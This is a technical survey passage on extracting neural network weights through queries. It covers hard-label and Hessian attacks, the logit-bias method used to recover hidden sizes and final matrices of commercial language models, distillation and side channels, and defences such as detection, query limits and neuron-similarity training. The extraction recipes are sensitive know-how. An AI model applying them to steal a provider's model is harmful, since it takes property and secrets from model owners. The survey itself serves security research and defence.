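*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) addressed the grouping step that Carlini and colleagues had left out. Two dual points of the same first-layer neuron have four normals, which lie in two planes that share the direction of w. These normals therefore span only three dimensions, whereas those of dual points from different neurons usually span four. Checking this takes far less work than the original test, which compares about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs.

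A second version estimates a signature from each dual point separately. In layers with many inputs, these estimates are almost parallel to the true weight vector, so a dot product shows whether two dual points belong to the same neuron. For 2,000 dual points, this reduced the grouping time from an estimated 847 hours to about a minute.

| Target | Recovered from labels | Queries | Time | Internal access |
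|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons | Signatures of layer 1 | 21 million | 3 minutes | none |
| Same network | Signatures of layer 2 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | none |
| Same network | 26 of 64 signatures in layer 3 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | none |
| Network with 3,072 inputs and 832 hidden neurons | Signatures of layer 1, and 238 of 256 in layer 2 | not comparable | 10.5 hours | gradients, to find dual points |
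| LeNet-5 with max pooling | both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours | none |

The first three rows are the strongest evidence that labels alone can reveal weights beyond the first layer of a fully connected network. They cover signatures but not signs, and the number of queries rises steeply after the first layer. For the larger network, finding the dual points required the network's own gradients, so the query count doesn't show how many queries an outside attacker would need.

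The shared kernel helps the attack on the convolutional network by letting it group dual points from different neurons in a channel and use them together. This attack needed about 13 times as many queries as the attack on raw outputs described earlier, but its largest weight error was about 10⁻¹¹.

### Labels and smooth activations

None of the label-only attacks in this section covers tanh, GELU or SiLU. They all need flat pieces of decision boundary that meet at sharp bends, and smooth activations produce a curved boundary. Qi and colleagues come closest by including ELU, which is curved for negative inputs but straight for positive ones.

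In principle, the curve of the boundary contains second-order information. Suppose the attacker starts at a point on the decision boundary and moves a small distance s along a unit vector t that is tangent to it. The boundary then departs from the tangent plane by about

(s²/2) |tᵀHt| / |∇g|,

where H is the Hessian of g at the starting point. A binary search can measure this distance, so labels can reveal how H acts along the boundary, divided by the unknown length of the gradient.

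The Hessian methods can't use these measurements directly. Each boundary point gives only the part of H that lies in its tangent plane, so every weight vector appears without its component along the normal. The tangent plane also turns from point to point, so the rank-one matrices change. An attacker would have to combine measurements from many differently oriented pieces of the boundary and fit an unknown scale for each. Each distance would also take dozens of queries to measure instead of a few, and small errors in locating the boundary would grow by a factor of 1/s².

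## How exposed are deployed models, and what protects them?

Most of the attacks described so far need inputs that the attacker can set to any real number, precise numerical outputs, and direct access to the part of the model under attack. Public AI services rarely offer this combination. Some systems that split a model between machines, or run it on a customer's device, come closer to offering it.

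### What a chat service accepts and returns

As of October 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists text, images, audio and files as inputs. The service returns generated text or audio. For some models, users can also request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. None of the listed options lets a user send a vector to a layer or read one back.

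Text users can't make the small input changes that finite differences need, because they can only choose among fixed tokens (about 100,000 in GPT-4). Images allow finer control because the user sets the pixel values, but common image formats store only 256 levels per colour, so the smallest step is about 0.004 of the full range. The effect of that step passes through every layer before it reaches the output, so a Hessian measured this way would mix together the weights of dozens of layers.

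Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, gave five reasons why the weight-recovery attacks of the time didn't scale to production language models: token inputs, activations other than ReLU, components such as attention and normalisation, size, and outputs of limited precision. Later work has weakened three of these. The Hessian attacks handle smooth activations, and Zheng and colleagues recovered a block with attention and normalisation, even in 16-bit arithmetic. Token inputs and size remain obstacles. The largest block in that attack had 1.05 million parameters, and LLaMA 65B has about 60,000 times as many.

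### Where an attacker can reach a layer directly

Hasan and Vassilev assume direct access to a layer, which could arise in modular systems or in split inference, where a phone might run the first blocks of a model and a server the rest. A dishonest user could replace the vectors the phone sends with any others, and so would not be limited to token inputs. But the server's answer normally comes from many layers, and the NIST attack applies directly only if the system runs a single feed-forward layer as a separate service and returns its output.

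Secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols, also involves precise numerical exchanges. It lets a client get a model's output without showing its data to the server or seeing the server's weights. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that research on secure inference assumes outputs don't reveal weights. Even a protocol that is perfectly secure in the formal sense, meaning it leaks nothing except the output, can leave a small network exposed to an attack that needs only outputs.

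### Queries at production size

Estimating a full Hessian by centred differences takes 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the input dimension, so doubling d roughly quadruples the count. The table is for a hypothetical layer that returns d four-byte numbers per query and answers 1,000 queries per second.

| Input dimension d | Queries | Time | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,193 | 8 seconds | 2 MB |
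| 768 | 1,179,649 | 20 minutes | 3.6 GB |
| 4,096 | 33,554,433 | 9 hours | 550 GB |
| 8,192 | 134,217,729 | 37 hours | 4.4 TB |

These query counts are for one layer, and a model with 32 blocks would need 32 times as many. An ungated feed-forward layer with m = 4d has about 8d² weights, so one set of queries contains only about a quarter as many queries as the layer has weights. For d = 4,096, the one-sided scheme would reduce the count to 8.4 million but would be less accurate.

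Separating the neurons may be harder than measuring the Hessians. For d = 4,096 and m = 16,384, the unknown directions contain 67 million numbers, while Hasan and Vassilev tested their factorisation on layers with only 128 neurons. Shi and Fu recovered gated layers with thousands of neurons, but mainly from 64-bit outputs.

### What researchers took from commercial language models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary text prompts to recover the hidden size (the number of coordinates in a model's internal vectors) of five OpenAI models and the final weight matrix of two of them.

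The attack uses linear algebra, not curvature. A language model's last step multiplies an internal vector with d coordinates by a matrix W, giving one raw output, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than d, so the logits can't vary freely. Suppose there are three tokens, d = 2, and W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The internal vector (2, 1) gives logits (2, 1, 3), and (1, 4) gives (1, 4, 5). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so all the logit vectors lie in a plane. In a real model, they lie in a d-dimensional space. If an attacker collects the logit vectors from enough random prompts as the columns of a matrix, the number of singular values well above the rounding error is d. The corresponding left singular vectors form a basis for the space, and the matrix with these vectors as columns equals WG for some unknown invertible d-by-d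 matrix G.

No query can reveal G completely, because a different final matrix W would produce the same outputs if the model's internal vectors changed to match. For a model with d = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, W has 131 million entries and G has 16.8 million, so an attacker can still recover most of the information in W.

The services returned only the log-probabilities of the top five tokens, not full lists of logits, but they let users raise or lower any token's logit by adding a bias. Attackers could combine these features to measure differences between logits. Suppose an unlikely token's logit is 8 below that of the most likely token. A bias of 10 raises it to 2 above, so both log-probabilities appear in the answer. Subtracting the bias from the new difference of 2 recovers the original difference of −8. Each query reveals four logits relative to the top token's, so measuring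 about 2,000 tokens on each of about 2,000 prompts takes roughly a million queries.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

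OpenAI had approved the experiment in advance and confirmed the sizes. The recovered entries of W had a typical error of at most 7·10⁻⁴ after the researchers used the true weights to correct for G. In an earlier test on open models, a random guess had an error of about 2·10⁻². The attack on babbage's matrix took up to 40 million queries, more than a full Hessian at d = 4,096 would need. The number of queries alone therefore wouldn't have protected these services from a Hessian attack, though the attack would have worked only if they accepted vectors as input.

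Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier, nonlinear layers.

### Access to probabilities in 2026

After Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI's October 2026 API reference still lists the logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities, but states that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. In July 2025, Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed both features as unsupported for reasoning models.

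In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user writes that no reasoning model has offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. But in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports still getting some from GPT-5.1, though other GPT-5 models returned an error. OpenAI presents its current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, as a reasoning model, so its users probably receive only generated output. The restriction may have nothing to do with theft, but it removes the log-probabilities that the cheapest version of the attack depended on.

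### Other ways to get a copy

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on answers collected through the ordinary interface, a method usually called distillation. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copying commercial embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that search engines can compare them by meaning. The researchers sent texts to services from OpenAI and Cohere, then trained smaller open models on the returned vectors. The copies were accurate and inexpensive to make, and a single copy could learn from both companies' models at once.

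Distillation is also a legitimate product, and OpenAI's reference describes an option to store a model's answers for use in the company's own distillation service. A provider therefore can't assume that every customer who collects answers for training is stealing, and has to judge who is collecting them and why.

**Side channels.** A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it processes. An attacker who holds the device can measure them and learn about a network's internal values. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) used such signals on a microcontroller to detect when individual ReLU neurons switched. This revealed critical points without any numerical output and made it possible to divide the network at each activation and recover the linear parts in between.

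The copies agreed with the originals on 93.2% of predictions for a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters, and on 88.4% for a shortened version of the image network MobileNetv1. The attack succeeded even though the ReLU code took the same time for every input, a known protection against side channels. Other researchers have induced memory faults to read some bits of the weights, then trained a copy that had to match those bits. According to Coqueret and colleagues, this worked on networks as complex as ResNet-34, but required certain types of memory and some of the training or test data.

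Someone who breaks into a provider's systems and copies the weight file gets every weight exactly, however large the model is. Restricting queries or outputs does not prevent this.

| Route | Access needed | Result | Largest targets so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessians or critical points | Chosen vectors and, usually, precise outputs | Weights | Single layers of language models; complete blocks with about a million parameters |
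| Last-layer attack | Text prompts and a logit bias | Hidden size and final matrix | Commercial language models |
| Distillation | Ordinary use | Functional copy | Commercial embedding models |
| Side channels | The device | Weights | Networks with 1.7 million parameters |
| Intrusion | The provider's systems | All weights, exactly | No limit in principle |

Distillation is probably the most practical of these routes for most commercial thieves, since it needs the least access. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues leave open whether weight-stealing attacks threaten developers more than distillation already does.

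### What an attacker gains from the weights

An attacker who has the weights can calculate exactly how the output responds to any change in the input. This makes it easier to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. Coqueret and colleagues computed adversarial examples on their two stolen networks, and 95.8% and 96.7% of them also worked on the originals. That is close to what someone with the original weights could achieve. An attacker with a poor functional copy would have less success, because the copy's gradients can differ from the target's even where the predictions agree. Accurate copies also help with membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data.

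Even partial recovery can reveal trade secrets. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report, citing competition and safety. Hidden size often correlates with total parameter count, so a competitor could use it to estimate the size of the whole model. This may be why OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the hidden sizes of its gpt-3.5-turbo models.

### Withholding numerical outputs

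In 2020, Carlini and colleagues expected that any of three defences would easily break their attack: detecting it, adding noise, or returning only the label. Attacks that need only the label appeared four years later, and attackers can often overcome noise and rounding by taking larger steps. Attacks still need far more resources when a model returns no numerical outputs, as the two attacks on LeNet-5 showed.

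Partly restricting what a service returns may not stop the last-layer attack. Suppose a service returns only the top token's probability but lets users apply a bias that lowers another token's logit by 1. If the top token has probability 0.60 and the other has 0.10, this bias raises the top probability to 0.64. An attacker can calculate the other token's probability from that increase. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered logits this way with about 6 bits of precision. Even without any probabilities, they could recover logits by adjusting the biases until the top token changed. Their most accurate version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the service returned the top five log-probabilities.

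Removing the logit bias stops all of these versions of the attack, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of that control and still block the attack. The provider could instead forbid requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. A provider that mainly wants to hide the model's size can add extra columns to the final matrix and feed them random noise. In one test, this made a GPT-2 model with 768 dimensions appear to have 1,024, with little effect on its predictions.

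### Query limits and detection

A query limit protects a model only if it is lower than the number of queries an attack needs. The attack by Liu and colleagues on an eight-layer MNIST network used 300 million queries, which would take 82 years at 10,000 per day. At the same rate, the 8,193 queries of the NIST attack would take less than a day. A stricter limit would also affect businesses that send many legitimate requests.

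Attackers can open many accounts, so a limit per customer isn't enough. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues considered defending against the last-layer attack by limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt, so that nobody learns enough logits to find the hidden size. The service would have to record all queries and pool them across users, which creates privacy risks. The limit also has to be independent of the true hidden size, or it would reveal that size.

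Detection looks more promising against Hessian attacks because their queries form a tight cluster. For a model with 64 input dimensions and a step of 0.3, the largest that Hasan and Vassilev used, all 8,193 queries lie within 0.85 of one another, whereas two random inputs are typically about 11 apart. Increasing the step to overcome rounding therefore doesn't hide the pattern. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones, but a detector that compares queries across accounts might still find them. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each of their users to help it detect abuse, which could make such comparisons easier.

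Expand-and-Cluster and averages based on Stein's identity use scattered inputs, so a detector that looks for closely spaced inputs would miss them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated earlier detectors of model theft. Hasan and Vassilev tested only rounding and noise as defenses, so their results don't show how well detection would work against their attack.

### Training neurons to be alike

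Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed what they called the first defence against cryptanalytic weight recovery. They add a training penalty that grows with the squared distance between the weight vectors of neurons in the same layer. The penalty does not slow the trained network, and it changes accuracy by less than 1%. Existing attacks extracted unprotected networks in between 14 minutes and four hours, but failed to extract the protected ones in 48 hours.

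They argue that similar ReLU neurons switch together, so the bend an attacker measures at a critical point would combine several weight vectors instead of revealing one. In a 2025 NC State University announcement, Kurian said "we know this mechanism works", while Aysu predicted that attackers would eventually find a way around such defences. Aysu also said that extraction attacks were already happening and becoming more frequent. The published attacks are research demonstrations, mostly on small networks.

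Kurian and Aysu illustrate their argument for the defence with two neurons that have identical weights and no biases, but the defence would fail in this example. If both neurons have weights (1, 2) and their output weights are 3 and 5, the attacker measures 3·(1, 2) + 5·(1, 2) = (8, 16). This is proportional to (1, 2), so the measurement gives the correct signature. The attacker also loses nothing by merging duplicate neurons. The defence can only work on neurons that are similar but not identical, and only if the attacker's steps cross both neurons' boundaries.

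Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, found that small steps rarely cross the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. In six protected networks trained on MNIST digits, with 8 to 64 neurons per hidden layer, no test around the critical points did so at steps of 3·10⁻⁵ or less.

The old attack had instead failed because it matched measurements too loosely. It groups measurements by neuron before combining them, and assigns two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their coordinates agree after rescaling. With 784 inputs, ten matching coordinates are enough. Similar weights caused so many false matches that the attack put all the neurons in a layer into one group.

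Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that uses every coordinate. It finds the single factor that best scales one measurement to the other, then checks how much difference remains. The measurements (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) match exactly in three coordinates, but the best factor is 0.53 and the remaining difference is 35% of the first measurement's length, so the rule treats them as different. A second check applies the same factor to the biases to distinguish neurons that have parallel weights but different biases.

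With the new rule, the share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, and the largest relative error was about 2·10⁻⁷. Wu and colleagues didn't recover the signs or the later layers, so they haven't shown a complete extraction. Even so, Kurian and Aysu's proposal to protect only the first layer to shield the rest no longer works.

Similar neurons may still hinder attackers when outputs are less precise, because attackers then need longer steps. At a step of 10⁻³, about 3% of the tests on the widest network crossed several boundaries. Training neurons to be similar could also hinder Hessian methods, which have trouble with nearly parallel weight vectors. Kurian and Aysu designed and tested this training for ReLU networks, so its effect on smooth networks is unknown.

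### Extra layers and unusual activations

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2021), which predates Kurian and Aysu's protection, adds "parasitic" layers to a finished network. These are small convolutional networks trained to return their input almost unchanged, apart from some noise. The predictions stay mostly the same, but an attacker has more neurons to recover, and every query requires more computation. Attacks have since progressed from about three hidden layers to eight in narrow networks, so a few added layers probably offer less protection now. Networks that contain ciphers have much stronger theoretical guarantees, but those apply to specially constructed networks, not to ordinary classifiers.

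A provider could also keep the activation function secret or use several in one network. As noted earlier, attackers can plausibly identify an unknown activation from a neuron's response. Mixed activations, the option that Qi and colleagues discuss, would probably bring little benefit against Hessian methods. If each neuron had its own smooth activation φ_j, the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer would be

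Σ v_j φ_j''(w_j·x + b_j) w_j w_jᵀ.

The activations change only the coefficients, so the same search still finds the weight directions. Mixing activations would mainly complicate the later steps that determine signs, lengths and biases. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can still complete those steps by isolating each neuron.
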